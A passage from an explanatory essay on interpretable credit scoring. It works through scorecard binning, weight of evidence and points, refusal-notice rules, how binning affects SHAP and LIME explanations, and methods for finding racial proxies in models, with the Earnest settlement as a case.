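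Another response is to list the good models and let people choose. A program called TreeFARMS finds all the small decision trees within a chosen distance of the best, and an interactive display lets users browse 1,365 of them for the Florida defendants. A lender could use such a list to reject trees that rely on postcodes, or on a feature that failed the checks on its history. The search takes a lot of memory and time. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) introduces an approximate method that cuts both by orders of magnitude and regularly recovers almost the whole set. Comparing different kinds of model is harder, because fast methods exist for only a few kinds. *CASHomon Sets* (2026) introduces a way to build one set that includes several kinds of model.

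### Rudin's case for short models

Breiman thought that accurate models generally had to be complex. In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) argues that the Rashomon effect, Breiman's own term for many models performing about equally well, shows otherwise for most data in tables. Outcomes such as loan default are noisy, meaning that people with identical features can have different outcomes. Noise makes it easy for a complex model to overfit, so the analyst has to use a simpler class of models, and a larger share of the models in that class then perform about equally well.

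Some of these should be simpler still, for a geometric reason. Suppose every complex model has a simple one within a distance δ, where nearby models make similar predictions. If ten separate balls of radius δ fit inside the Rashomon set, each ball contains a simple model, so the set contains at least ten simple models.

The FICO data support this argument. A tree with seven end points was right about 72% of the time, and an additive model with 11 of the 23 features was right 72.3% of the time, compared with 72.2% for an eight-layer neural network. FICO had released the data for a competition to explain opaque models, on the assumption that no readable model would be accurate enough. Rudin also cites Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at FICO. Hoadley told Breiman in 2001 that all his models with 27 to 36 features performed equally well on test data. His scorecard slightly outperformed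 a neural network with 2,000 weights.

Readable models can also lead to better data. When Rudin's team predicted manhole fires and explosions in New York, complex methods did no better than logistic regression. Power engineers could understand the simpler model, and their comments helped the team correct the dataset and redefine the problem.

This evidence is strong for models of moderate length and weaker for very short ones. Hoadley's result doesn't cover a card with five features, and Rudin and colleagues wrote in 2021 that there is "almost always a tradeoff of accuracy with sparsity", especially for extremely small models. Longer interpretable models can also do worse than opaque ones. On one of Chang and colleagues' datasets, which recorded deaths in intensive care, an opaque random forest had an AUC of 86.0%, while the best additive model had 83.5%. A builder therefore needs to compare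 short and long models on the data at hand. *Model Class Selection* (2025) offers statistical tests for cases where no model of a simple kind can match the complex ones.

### How far this answers Kleinberg and Mullainathan

Kleinberg and Mullainathan compare a simple rule with the true values v(x). Rudin, Zhong and colleagues cite them and agree that simplifying a fixed function usually reduces accuracy. But people building a model in practice have only a limited number of noisy records, and the best complex model they can fit is often no more accurate than a short one. This is a good answer to the claim about efficiency, because the better rule that the theorem guarantees may be only slightly better, and there may be no way to find it.

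The answer also weakens the second result. In Kleinberg and Mullainathan's model, group membership is useful only as a clue to the dropped features, so adding it can recover at most the accuracy lost by dropping them. In the loan example, leaving out the payment record raises the average squared error of the predicted chances by 0.0158, and adding group membership lowers it by 0.0016, about a tenth as much. If a short model loses almost no accuracy, a lender can gain very little on average from using group membership.

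However, the right way to measure the loss depends on the decision. If the lender simply predicts repayment for anyone whose chance is above 50%, the income-only rule is right about 1,480 of the 2,000 applicants, or 74%. The rule with both features makes the same predictions, so by that measure the payment record adds nothing. Yet dropping it produced both of Kleinberg and Mullainathan's effects, because the lender was ranking people. The effects appeared despite noise in the outcomes, since a tenth of even the best applicants default. AUC is a better test because it measures ranking. The short FICO model does well on it too, with 79.0% compared with 79.9% for the best opaque model.

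Rudin's argument is less helpful on equity. A tiny average loss can fall mainly on a small group, as it did when Chang and colleagues removed race from the census model. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues propose picking the fairest model in the Rashomon set, but this helps only if the set contains a fair one.

Langlade, Ferry and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Sparsity within Rashomon sets*, studied scorecards, the kind of model that the theorems leave open. Using five samples of 500 Taiwanese credit-card customers, they calculated the most and least favourable treatment of women that any near-optimal scorecard could give. A scorecard counted as near-optimal if its error was no more than a tenth of the way from the best scorecard's error to that of a rule that gives everyone the more common answer. With up to 15 non-zero weights, the share of women predicted to default ranged, on average,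 from 21.5 percentage points above the men's share to 12.0 points below it. With up to nine weights, it ranged from 12.4 points above to 0.9 points above. Langlade and colleagues conclude that a nine-weight scorecard this accurate inevitably disadvantages women. The averages support this, but the 0.9-point figure had a standard deviation of almost 11 points across the samples, so some samples may well have allowed a scorecard that treated women no worse than men. The narrowing of the range is better supported, because it also appeared in their census and Florida data.

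Rudin's argument also applies only to the features a builder starts with. When a short model matches a complex one on the same 23 features, the builder learns that the short model loses little of the information in those features, but learns nothing about facts that nobody put on the list, such as Ana's hospital stay.

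## Grouping values into bins and points: a scorecard worked through

After choosing a short list of features, the builder of a scorecard still has to decide how finely to record each one. A scorecard can't give separate points to every possible number of years at an address, so the builder replaces the number with the interval it falls in. This is called *binning*, and everyone in the same bin gets the same points. In terms of f(φ(x)), binning is part of φ. The finished card shows the bins but not how the people inside them differ.

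The guide to *Rprofet*, a credit-scoring software package, gives the usual order of work. The builder bins the features, measures each bin by its weight of evidence and each feature by its information value, and selects features. The builder then fits a logistic regression to the selected features and converts its weights into points. Finally, the builder applies the scorecard to past cases not used to build it.

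### Weight of evidence and information value

Suppose a lender has records of 1,000 past borrowers, of whom 115 defaulted. To group borrowers by how long they have lived at their current address, the lender might start with one bin for each year, then merge neighbouring bins that are too small or too alike until four remain.

| Years at address | People | Defaults | Default rate | Share of all repayers | Share of all defaulters | Weight of evidence | Contribution to information value |
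|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 | 200 | 40 | 20% | 18.1% | 34.8% | −0.65 | 0.109 |
| 1 to 3 | 300 | 30 | 10% | 30.5% | 26.1% | +0.16 | 0.007 |
| 3 to 8 | 300 | 15 | 5% | 32.2% | 13.0% | +0.90 | 0.173 |
| Over 8 | 200 | 30 | 15% | 19.2% | 26.1% | −0.31 | 0.021 |
| Total | 1,000 | 115 | 11.5% | 100% | 100% | | 0.310 |

The risk falls for the first eight years and then rises again.

*Weight of evidence* compares a bin's share of the good outcomes with its share of the bad ones, the ratio that TIBCO's *Weight of Evidence (WoE) Overview* also uses:

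W = ln(share of all repayers in the bin / share of all defaulters in the bin).

For people with over eight years at their address, this is ln(0.192 / 0.261), or about −0.31. A value of zero means the bin has the same mix of repayers and defaulters as the whole sample, and a positive value means lower risk. Some software inverts the ratio, which reverses every sign, so readers need to check which version a table uses.

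*Information value* turns the bins' weights of evidence into one number for the whole feature:

IV = Σ (share of repayers − share of defaulters) × W,

where the sum runs over the bins. The two factors always have the same sign, so no bin can lower the total. The result is zero only if every bin has the same mix of outcomes. By a common rule of thumb, a feature below 0.02 is useless, one between 0.02 and 0.1 is weak, and one above 0.3 is strong. Above 0.5, builders get suspicious, because a feature that predicts so well may contain information that somebody recorded after the loan had gone bad. At 0.31, years at address just counts as strong.

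### From logistic regression to points

Logistic regression estimates the logarithm of the odds, which here means the chance of repaying divided by the chance of defaulting. With weights of evidence as its inputs, the model is

ln(odds) = α + β₁W₁ + β₂W₂ + … + βₚWₚ.

Fitting sets the starting value α and one multiplier β for each feature. If years at address is the only feature, α is ln(885 / 115), or 2.04, and β is exactly 1, so the model reproduces the default rate in each bin. With several features, the multipliers usually move away from 1 because the model splits the shared effect of overlapping features among them. A negative multiplier is a warning sign, since it gives more points to the bins with higher default rates.

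This is already an additive model, and the online textbook chapter *Logistic Regression and the Scorecard* proves that it is equivalent to a scorecard. All that remains is to change the units. The lender makes two arbitrary choices, which are the score that should correspond to some particular odds and the number of points that should double the odds. In an example in the documentation of the scorecard package toad, taken from a standard textbook on credit scoring, 600 points means odds of 50 to 1 and every 20 points doubles them. If

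score = offset + factor × ln(odds),

then doubling the odds adds factor × ln 2 to the score. That has to equal 20 points, so

factor = 20 / ln 2 = 28.85

and

offset = 600 − 28.85 × ln 50 = 487.12.

A borrower the lender knows nothing about has odds of repaying of 885 to 115 and starts at 487.12 + 28.85 × 2.04, or 546 points. Each bin adds 28.85 × β × W. With β equal to 1, the four bins are worth −19, +5, +26 and −9 points. Someone who has lived at the same address for ten years therefore scores 537. By the same formula, that score means odds of about 5.6 to 1 and a 15% chance of default, which matches the table. Many lenders also spread the starting value over the features so that no line on the card is negative, but this doesn't change anyone's total.

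### Merging the bins at three years

The builder might find four bins too many for one feature on a card with ten, and merge them into two, under and over three years. The first bin has 500 people and 70 defaults, which gives a default rate of 14% and a weight of evidence of −0.23. The second also has 500 people but 45 defaults, which gives a rate of 9% and a weight of evidence of +0.27. The bins are worth −7 and +8 points.

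| Years at address | Observed default rate | Points with four bins | Points with two bins | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 | 20% | −19 | −7 | +12 |
| 1 to 3 | 10% | +5 | −7 | −12 |
| 3 to 8 | 5% | +26 | +8 | −18 |
| Over 8 | 15% | −9 | +8 | +17 |

The card now scores a longer stay as safer. This is correct for the two bins, since people who had stayed more than three years defaulted less often as a group. But people who had stayed over eight years now get a bonus instead of a penalty, and the 17 extra points overstate their odds of repaying by a factor of about 1.8. The card predicts that 9% of them will default, but 15% did.

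Nothing on the two-line card would make anyone suspicious, since most people expect a settled borrower to be a safe one. With the four-line card, an analyst might notice the 15% and discover, for example, that many of these borrowers had moved without telling the lender, so its records showed ten years at an address they had left long ago. A builder should look for this kind of fault in the history of each candidate feature, but merging the lines removes the clue to it.

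Information value falls from 0.31 to 0.06, so a strong feature becomes a weak one. If the builder measures information value after merging and keeps only features above 0.1, they will leave years at address off the scorecard. The number of bins only partly explains the drop, as a comparison of two ways to make three bins shows.

| Bins | Default rates | Information value | Points for over 8 years |
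|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1; 1 to 3; 3 to 8; over 8 | 20%, 10%, 5%, 15% | 0.31 | −9 |
| Under 1; 1 to 8; over 8 | 20%, 7.5%, 15% | 0.24 | −9 |
| Under 1; 1 to 3; over 3 | 20%, 10%, 9% | 0.15 | +8 |
| Under 3; over 3 | 14%, 9% | 0.06 | +8 |

Both three-bin versions take up the same space on a card. The one that keeps the last group separate preserves most of the information, while the one in which risk falls steadily from bin to bin loses half of it. But a builder can't choose bins by information value alone, because merging bins never raises it, so finer bins score at least as high even when the extra detail is noise.

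### The case for coarse bins and a steady trend

The best argument for merging bins is noise. If a bin has 20 people and three of them default, one more default lowers the bin's points by about 10. In a bin of 200 people with 30 defaults, one more lowers them by about 1. The points for a very small bin could therefore change a lot each time the lender refits the card, and applicants would gain or lose points for reasons unrelated to their own behaviour. A bin with no defaults has no usable weight of evidence, because the formula divides by zero.

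Builders often go further and require a *monotonic* trend, in which risk only falls or only rises as the feature increases. *Model Validation Practice in Banking* (Sudjianto and Zhang, 2024), a guide based on experience checking banks' models, recommends monotonic features as one way to make a model interpretable. Its example is income, because higher incomes generally go with better credit. *Weight of Evidence (WOE)*, a guide for the scorecardmodel package, adds that a steady trend is easier to validate and to explain to regulators.

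Forcing a steady trend has a statistical justification as well as a presentational one. If there are good reasons to expect risk to fall as income rises, a small increase in the default rate between two middle income bands is more likely to be sampling noise than a real difference between borrowers, and forcing the trend removes it. The argument is weaker for years at address, because it isn't obvious that the twentieth year is as informative about a borrower as the second.

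A steady trend also lets a lender give customers the sensible advice that a longer stay would help. With the four-bin card, the lender would have to explain that a longer stay helps until the eighth year and then hurts, which sounds arbitrary and might tempt people to misreport when they moved in.

Sudjianto and Zhang also recommend binning a feature such as age, which they say can make it more interpretable "while still retaining its predictive power". They don't test this claim, and the example of years at address shows that it depends on where the bins are cut. A sensible builder would force a steady trend where a reversal is small, based on few people or absent from a later sample. But the builder first needs to know whether a reversal like the one after eight years is real.

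### Looking for lost structure inside a bin

A builder who has kept the fine bins can easily check each merged bin by comparing the default rates of the fine bins inside it. If the rates are close, merging has lost little information.

The bin for over three years contains 300 people with a default rate of 5% and 200 with a rate of 15%. If both groups really had the same 9% risk, the gap between their observed rates would have a standard error of

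√(0.09 × 0.91 × (1/300 + 1/200)) = 0.026,

or 2.6 percentage points. The actual gap of 10 points is 3.8 times as large, and chance would produce one that size less than once in 5,000 samples. With 60 and 40 people and the same two rates, the gap would be only 1.7 times its standard error, and chance would produce it about one time in eleven. A builder with so few records could reasonably merge the bins and check again when there were more.

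The first merged bin also fails the test. People with under one year at their address defaulted twice as often as those with one to three years, and this gap is 3.2 times its standard error. The two-bin card therefore hides a real difference within each bin, although only the difference in the second bin reverses the direction of the points.

Raw default rates can exaggerate the problem once the card has other features. Perhaps many people with over eight years at their address are retired, and the card already takes points off for their low incomes. It is therefore better to compare the number of defaults the whole card predicts in each fine bin with the number that happened. With years at address alone, the two-bin card predicts 27 defaults among people with three to eight years and 18 among those with over eight, but the actual numbers were 15 and 30. If other features brought both predictions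 close to the actual numbers, the merged bin would be harmless.

The comparison should use records that the builder did not use to choose the cuts, since a gap found by searching through many possible cuts will look more convincing than it is. The comparison also can't reveal differences within the finest bins. If borrowers with eight to fifteen years at their address are safe and those with more than fifteen are not, a lender that recorded only "over 8" can't detect the difference.

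### Reading reasons for refusal off the points

Scorecards are popular partly because of the letters lenders have to write when they refuse credit. In the United States, Regulation B requires these lenders to give applicants specific reasons or tell them that they can ask for them. Under the rule's text, as reproduced by BankersOnline, the reasons must be the principal ones, and it is not enough to say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score.

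The CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, describes two acceptable ways to choose the reasons from a scorecard. Both pick the features on which the applicant's points fell furthest below an average, taken either over all applicants or over only those whose total was at or slightly above the pass mark. Lenders can also use any other method that gives substantially similar results.

Suppose a third applicant, Cara, has lived at the same address for ten years. Her lender uses the four-bin version of years at address along with three other features. Everyone starts at 546 points and the pass mark is 530. Cara scores 506.

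| Feature | Cara's points | Average of all applicants | Cara's shortfall | Average of those who just passed | Cara's shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments | −25 | +3 | 28 | −6 | 19 |
| Years at address | −9 | +4 | 13 | −3 | 6 |
| Recent credit enquiries | −10 | +2 | 12 | −3 | 7 |
| Income | +4 | +2 | None | −1 | None |

If the lender gives two reasons, the first method produces late payments and years at address, while the second produces late payments and credit enquiries. Her points and the decision are the same in both cases. The commentary doesn't set a number of reasons but advises that more than four are unlikely to help, so the choice of average can determine whether an applicant is told about a feature.

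With two bins and everything else the same, Cara would have scored 523 and still failed. But her 8 points for years at address would be above the average of 0.5 for all applicants. By that method, her years at address could not be a reason for refusing her, and she would have no cause to ask whether the lender had recorded them correctly.

The four-bin card can lead to rejections that are hard to understand from the notice. According to the commentary, a lender need not say how or why a feature counted against someone, and may write "length of residence" rather than "too short a period of residence". The checklist on the first sample form in the CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002* uses the same three words. They are clear enough if longer is always better, but Cara, after ten years in one place, would probably assume that the lender had made a mistake. *Logistic Regression and the Scorecard*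 calls a good scorecard "trivial to explain" to somebody who gets such a letter. That is true of the arithmetic, but the letter doesn't include it. A lender that keeps a reversal in its card should state the direction even though the rule doesn't require it.

The reasons must also relate only to features that the system scored. The lender has to give the real reasons even when the applicant can't see how they relate to creditworthiness, as with the commentary's example, "age of automobile". The appendix adds that ticking the nearest item on a checklist is not enough. If a lender counts only references from banks, its notice must say "insufficient bank references", not "insufficient credit references". Under these rules, even the most accurate notice Ana could receive would not mention her hospital stay.

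A feature can be the output of another company's scorecard. Many lenders buy a credit score from an outside company, and a separate law requires them to pass on up to four key factors behind it, or five if the number of recent enquiries is one of them. The commentary says the lender must still give the reasons for its own decision.

### Which rules on refusal notices apply now

The CFPB recently changed much of Regulation B, but not the rules on refusal notices. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, a law firm's summary, describes a final rule of April 2026 that took effect on July 21. The rule removed liability for disparate impact, meaning neutral-looking practices that produce unequal results for protected groups, as the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* also sets out. It also narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants and restricted lending programmes for disadvantaged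 groups. According to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), two organisations sued over these three changes in October 2026. Their case is unlikely to affect refusal notices, since none of the changes concerns them.

The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists two circulars on refusal notices that the agency withdrew on May 12, 2025. One dealt with decisions based on complex algorithms. The other, *Circular 2023-03* (2023), warned that picking reasons from the checklist satisfies the rule only if those reasons are specific and are the main ones. Lenders no longer have that explanation of how the rule applies to AI, but the duty itself is in the regulation, and under the appendix it is still not enough to pick the nearest item on a checklist. States can also act. Massachusetts's 2025 settlement with the student lender Earnest addressed refusal notices.

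Colorado will require more from January 1, 2027. Banks must then tell customers when they use AI in decisions that affect them, show them all the data that AI used to refuse a loan, and let them correct errors, according to Crosman's *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (2026). PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports that the state has adopted detailed rules, which also cover loan servicing and debt collection. If the law applied to Cara's scorecard, she could check that the lender had recorded the right number of years at her address, but a list of data would not tell her where the lender had cut the bins.

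### How binning changes SHAP and LIME explanations

Lenders that use opaque models can't read reasons off a points table, so many use a separate method to assign each feature a share of the prediction, called an *attribution*. SHAP and LIME are two of the most common methods, and both depend on how the features are represented.

SHAP starts from the model's average prediction and measures how the prediction changes as it adds features one at a time. Because the changes depend on the order, SHAP averages them over all possible orders. Suppose a model with two features, age and income, predicts an 80% chance of repayment on average. For one applicant, it predicts 70% given only age, 78% given only income, and 60% given both. Age lowers the prediction by 10 points if it comes first and by 18 if it comes second, so its SHAP value is −14. The changes for income are −2 and −10, so its SHAP value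 is −6. The two values add up to the full 20-point drop from the average.

For a scorecard, the SHAP value of a feature is the applicant's points for that feature minus the comparison group's average. Apart from the sign, this is the CFPB's method with all applicants as the reference. Before rounding, Cara's SHAP value for years at address is −12.7 points with four bins and +7.5 with two.

LIME makes many slightly altered copies of a case and records the model's prediction for each. It then fits a small linear model to these predictions, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original case. The small model's coefficients are the explanation, so they describe the slope of the original model around that case.

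*SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (Hwang, Bell and colleagues, 2025) uses census survey data from Virginia. One of the tasks was to predict which of 46,144 people earned more than $50,000. The model was XGBoost, a widely used kind of boosted trees. In one set of experiments, the team grouped age into bins and trained a new model for each binning. The fewer the bins, the less important age appeared on average. For people whose most important feature had been age, it often fell by three to five places in the ranking, and in some cases its position changed by as many as 20 places.

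Other experiments kept the trained model fixed and changed only how age or race was encoded in its input. For one person, replacing exact ages with 12 bins moved age from the most important feature to the fifth without changing the model's prediction. In a second task, predicting who had public health insurance, grouping White and Black residents into one category brought the importance of race close to zero. Hwang and colleagues also measured how often the attributions still added up to the model's original decision. The attributions did so for at least 98% of people when the team grouped races. For age in the income task, the figure was 88.6% with two bins and 94.7% with six, so very coarse bins changed some decisions. A model's owner can use choices like these to make a protected feature look less important than it is.

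*When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (Patel, November 2026) adds two controls and a comparison with LIME. Patel trained a random forest, which averages many decision trees, to predict high incomes from 1994 US census data. Patel then kept the model fixed and replaced exact ages with the midpoints of three, five or ten bins. The bins had either equal widths or equal numbers of people, and Patel explained the same 120 predictions under all six schemes.

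The first control was for randomness. SHAP and LIME both work from random samples, so two runs on the same case give slightly different answers. Patel measured this variation and compared the effect of binning with it. Across the six schemes, the typical change in SHAP's attribution for age was 2.4 to 59 times SHAP's own variation. LIME's change exceeded its own variation in only two schemes, both with three bins. A user who compared single runs of LIME with five or ten bins could not have told the effect of binning from noise.

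The second control was for changes in the predictions. Binning changed the predicted class for 0.8% to 5.8% of the 120 people. The model's AUC was 0.914 with exact ages and at least 0.909 with binned ages. Yet 45% to 94% of people, depending on the scheme, had an unusually large change in SHAP's attribution for age while their predicted class stayed the same. A builder who checked only accuracy would have missed these changes.

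Patel doesn't treat this as a defect in SHAP. With three bins of equal width, the model receives an age of 29.2 for everyone under about 41. The study proves that SHAP then gives exactly the explanation it would give for someone who really is 29.2, provided the comparison group's ages are binned the same way. A 40-year-old therefore gets an accurate explanation of a prediction about someone eleven years younger. SHAP values must add up to the difference between the prediction and the average, so any change in the prediction has to show up in them, whereas LIME's slopes can stay the same while the intercept of its small model absorbs the change. This difference helps explain why LIME's explanations changed less, though the study's design can't separate it from other possible causes.

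Binning hardly changed the importance rankings. On a scale where 1 means an identical order, the typical agreement between the rankings before and after binning was never below 0.979, and for the typical person the five most important features stayed the same. Hwang and colleagues found moves of up to 20 places, but they followed age alone and included the extreme cases, while Patel compared whole rankings of 12 features and reported the typical case. Hwang and colleagues' income data had only eight features, but a move of 20 places was possible because the ranking counted each category of a feature such as occupation as a separate entry. Patel also found that age moved by at least one place for 80% of people under SHAP with the coarsest equal-width bins.

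Patel's result is reassuring for someone who only wants to know which features mattered most, though it comes from one dataset, one model and one binned feature. It is less reassuring for a lender with a scorecard. In the main experiment, Patel's forest learned from exact ages and received binned ages only afterwards. In a second experiment, a forest that learned from five age bins gave attributions that differed from the original ones by roughly twice as much. A scorecard always learns from its bins. If the builder merges a risky group with a safer one before fitting, the scorecard never learns separate risks for the two groups, so no explanation of the scorecard can show them.

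## Searching a readable model for proxies

A person can sometimes find a likely proxy by reading the list of features. Earnest, an American student lender, once used a scorecard to decide who could refinance a student loan and at what rate. People had chosen its variables and weights because they expected them to predict default, according to the *Assurance of Discontinuance* that settled the Massachusetts Attorney General's case against the company. Until September 2017, one variable was the *cohort default rate*, a government figure for how often a college's former students default on their loans.

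This figure describes the applicant's college, so two people with the same income, debts and payment record could get different scores because of how other borrowers from their colleges had repaid. Colleges also differ in the racial mix of their students, so the feature could track race. The office alleged that Black and Hispanic applicants were more likely than White applicants to lose points for it, which affected approvals and loan terms. The document does not quantify the gap. The office also alleged that Earnest had never tested its models for disparate impact. Company policy required written confirmation that each new criterion complied with its fair-lending rules, but the compliance officer had never received any.

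Earnest denied the allegations and settled without admitting anything, so no court weighed the evidence. The company agreed to pay $2.5 million, as the office announced in *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025). It also agreed to stop using the cohort default rate and a feature for school rank, to test its models every year, and to adopt methods that ensure "the use of interpretable models". But the scorecard was already interpretable. Anyone at Earnest could have read the line about colleges, but if the allegations are right, the company did not compare that line's effects on different groups.

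Applicants couldn't read the card, so they depended on their refusal notices to learn why they were declined. Employees who declined someone by hand chose up to three reasons from a drop-down menu. Some versions of the menu left out educational variables, although the models used the cohort default rate, school rank and type of degree. The office alleged that employees picked another reason when the real one was missing. An applicant declined because of a college's default rate might therefore have received a letter giving a different reason.

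The office relied on both federal credit law and the state's consumer protection law. The federal argument has been weaker since the CFPB changed Regulation B. The Federal Trade Commission has also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims, as Berry (2026) reports in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*. The state-law argument doesn't depend on either agency.

### Association and influence

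Banning two features by name leaves open whether the remaining ones can do the same work together. Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson (2018), in *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, offer a way to check. They consider a linear model

Ŷ = β₁X₁ + β₂X₂ + … + βₙXₙ,

where each X is a feature and each β is its weight. A *component* P is any part of this sum that keeps between none and all of each term:

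P = α₁β₁X₁ + α₂β₂X₂ + … + αₙβₙXₙ, with every α between 0 and 1.

The *association* of a component with a protected attribute Z is their squared correlation,

Cov(P, Z)² / (Var(P) × Var(Z)),

which runs from 0 to 1. Its *influence* is Var(P) / Var(Ŷ). The reason for using variance is that if everyone's value of P were swapped for that of a random other person, the average squared change in the output would be proportional to Var(P). A model uses a proxy if some component has an association of at least ε and an influence of at least δ, where the person doing the check chooses both thresholds. The two measures correspond to Tschantz's capacity and use.

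Suppose Z = X₁ + X₂, where X₁ and X₂ are independent features, each with a variance of 1. The covariance of X₁ with Z is 1 and the variance of Z is 2, so the association of X₁ with Z is 1² / (1 × 2) = 0.5. The same is true of X₂. But the association of their sum with Z is 2² / (2 × 2) = 1, because the sum is Z itself.

Now suppose a lender's model is Ŷ = 2X₁ + X₂ + 2X₃, where X₃ also has a variance of 1 and is unrelated to the other two.

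| Component | Association with Z | Influence |
|---|---|---|
| 2X₁ | 0.5 | 0.44 |
| X₂ | 0.5 | 0.11 |
| 2X₃ | 0 | 0.44 |
| 2X₁ + X₂ | 0.9 | 0.56 |
| X₁ + X₂ | 1.0 | 0.22 |
| The whole model | 0.5 | 1.00 |

Two of the features together reproduce Z exactly, yet a reviewer who checked each feature against a limit of 0.6 would pass all three, and the model's output would pass as well. The strongest proxy takes half of the first term, so the search has to allow fractions. Taking the whole term lowers the association to 0.9 but raises the influence from 0.22 to 0.56.

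Weaker features can add up in the same way. If Z were the sum of 20 independent features with equal variances, each feature would have an association of 0.05 with Z, but the sum of any ten would have an association of 0.5.

There are infinitely many components, so Yeom and colleagues turn the search into a geometry problem. They treat each term as an arrow whose length is its standard deviation, and the correlation between two terms determines the angle between their arrows. Components whose association with Z meets the threshold lie inside a cone around the arrow for Z, or inside the opposite cone if the correlation is negative. They then search each cone for the longest arrow, which represents the most influential component in that cone.

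If the exact version of this search finishes, it shows whether the model contains a proxy, but it sometimes stops early. A faster version replaces a component's length with the combined length of its parts. The combined length is never less than the true length, so the fast search can't miss a proxy, but it can flag a component that isn't one. Both ran in under a second on the datasets that Yeom and colleagues tried. A scorecard also adds up separate terms, so a lender can run the same search with each feature's points in place of βX.

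### Results on two crime datasets

The first dataset, Communities and Crimes, combines 1990 US census data with 1995 FBI crime reports for 1,994 communities. Yeom and colleagues removed the variables that measured race directly and those with missing data, which left 90. They fitted a linear model to predict each community's rate of violent crime. Z was the percentage of residents who were Black minus the percentage who were White.

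One component drew on 58 of the 90 variables and had an influence of 0.34. Its association with race (Z) was 0.85, compared with 0.73 for the most strongly associated single variable. Exempting any one variable made little difference, because the others yielded proxies that were nearly as strong.

The model's output had an association of 0.65 with Z, compared with 0.48 for the actual crime rate. Yeom and colleagues say that the model amplified the bias in the data. At least part of the increase probably has a more benign cause. Random variation in crime from place to place weakens the actual crime rate's correlation with Z, and the model's predictions leave that variation out.

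Another component had an association of 0.40 and an influence of 14.5, so it varied far more than the whole model. This is possible because other terms cancelled most of it. An influence above 1 is hard to interpret because the measure depends partly on how a model splits its weight among overlapping features, even when the split changes nobody's score. For example, of the equivalent scorecards for two credit agencies' counts of late payments, the one worth −15n + 5n contains the component −15n, whose influence is (15/10)² = 2.25, while the one worth −10n has no component with an influence above 1.

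Yeom and colleagues argue that a proxy can still matter when the rest of the model cancels it out. Suppose a police department's model is biased against one race, and the department arbitrarily lowers the scores of some members of that race until the group averages match. The overall association with race is then zero, but the model still treats the other members unfairly. This is a good reason to look inside a model whose averages are equal. The argument is less convincing for the component with an influence of 14.5, where the cancelling may come only from overlapping census variables.

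The second dataset was the Strategic Subject List, which the Chicago Police Department used to score people's risk of being involved in a shooting, as victim or perpetrator. The scoring model had eight inputs, including age, past arrests for violent offences and gang membership. Yeom and colleagues didn't have this model, so they fitted a linear one to the published scores and inputs of 290,085 people. The linear model explained about 80% of the variation in scores. The table shows the most influential proxies for race they found at four association thresholds, along with the fast search's upper limit.

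| Minimum association with race | Highest influence found | Upper limit from the fast search |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.226 | 0.668 |
| 0.03 | 0.109 | 0.382 |
| 0.04 | 0.043 | 0.143 |
| 0.05 | 0.008 | 0.027 |

These proxies are weak compared with those in the first dataset, and the proxies for gender are weaker still. But the search examined an imitation of the police model, so it could have missed a proxy in the 20% of variation that the imitation didn't capture. The search also covered only people already on the list, so it can't show whether race affected who was put on the list.

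### Exempt variables

A lender may have good reason to use a feature that differs between groups, so Yeom and colleagues let the reviewer name one *exempt variable*, X₁. A proxy P is exempt if what remains after the reviewer removes X₁ from P is no longer a proxy, and if P is not much more strongly associated with Z than X₁ alone is.

The second condition is needed because a harmless feature can make an exempt one a more accurate proxy. Suppose the exempt feature X₁ is a noisy measure of Z, and X₂ is unrelated to Z but cancels the noise, so that X₁ + X₂ = Z. Removing X₁ leaves only X₂, which isn't a proxy. Without the second condition, a model allowed to use X₁ could therefore use Z itself.

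In their Chicago analysis, Yeom and colleagues exempted gang membership, which had the strongest association with both race and gender and is a plausible cause of involvement in violence. Every component that still counted as a proxy had an association with race below 0.033. Much of the proxy use therefore came from gang membership. The exemption is harder to justify if gang membership means that a police officer recorded someone as a member. The feature would then contain a past official decision, like many of those in Rotterdam's welfare model, and exempting it would hide the pattern that most needs checking.

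### The Input Accountability Test

Yeom and colleagues let the reviewer choose the exemption. In *Algorithmic Discrimination and Input Accountability under the Civil Rights Acts*, Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2020) propose the Input Accountability Test, a rule for deciding which inputs are acceptable. The rule comes from US employment law, which requires an employer to justify a practice that hurts a protected group by showing that the business needs it. The test has four steps for each feature.

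1. Name the quality that the decision is meant to measure, called the target, and check that the law accepts it. For lending, courts accept creditworthiness.
2. Using past cases, fit the regression X = a + bT + e, where X is the feature and T is the target. The residual e is the part of the feature that the target doesn't explain.
3. Check whether e is correlated with the protected attribute.
4. If it is, exclude the feature.

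The main example is *Dothard v. Rawlinson*, a 1977 case in which a prison required its officers to have a minimum height and weight. The prison argued that bigger people are stronger. The Supreme Court rejected this defence and noted that the prison could have tested strength directly.

Bartlett and colleagues simulated a similar prison with 800 officers and 1,200 applicants. A minimum height of 5 feet 10 inches excluded 93% of the women who applied and 61% of the men. That gap alone doesn't show that the rule is unfair, because the simulated women were also weaker on average. But after the researchers controlled for strength, female officers were still about 35 percentage points less likely than male officers to meet the height requirement, so it failed the test. A minimum muscle mass passed, with a gap of 1.3 points that could easily have been due to chance.

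The best defence of the test is that accuracy isn't enough to justify a feature. If default is slightly more common in one neighbourhood, a lender can improve its predictions by lowering the score of everyone who lives there, including the people who would have repaid. The test is designed to catch this while still allowing differences between groups that come from the target itself. It is also more practical than banning every feature that correlates with race. *Equal Protection Under Algorithms* (Yang and Dobbie, 2019) finds that nearly all the inputs to predictive algorithms are correlated with race. Because a feature that fails the test must be removed, lenders also have a reason to look for a more direct measure to replace it.

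Applied to Earnest's card, the test would compare Black and White borrowers who repaid. If the Black borrowers had attended colleges with higher default rates than the White borrowers had, the cohort default rate would fail the test. The settlement document doesn't include this comparison.

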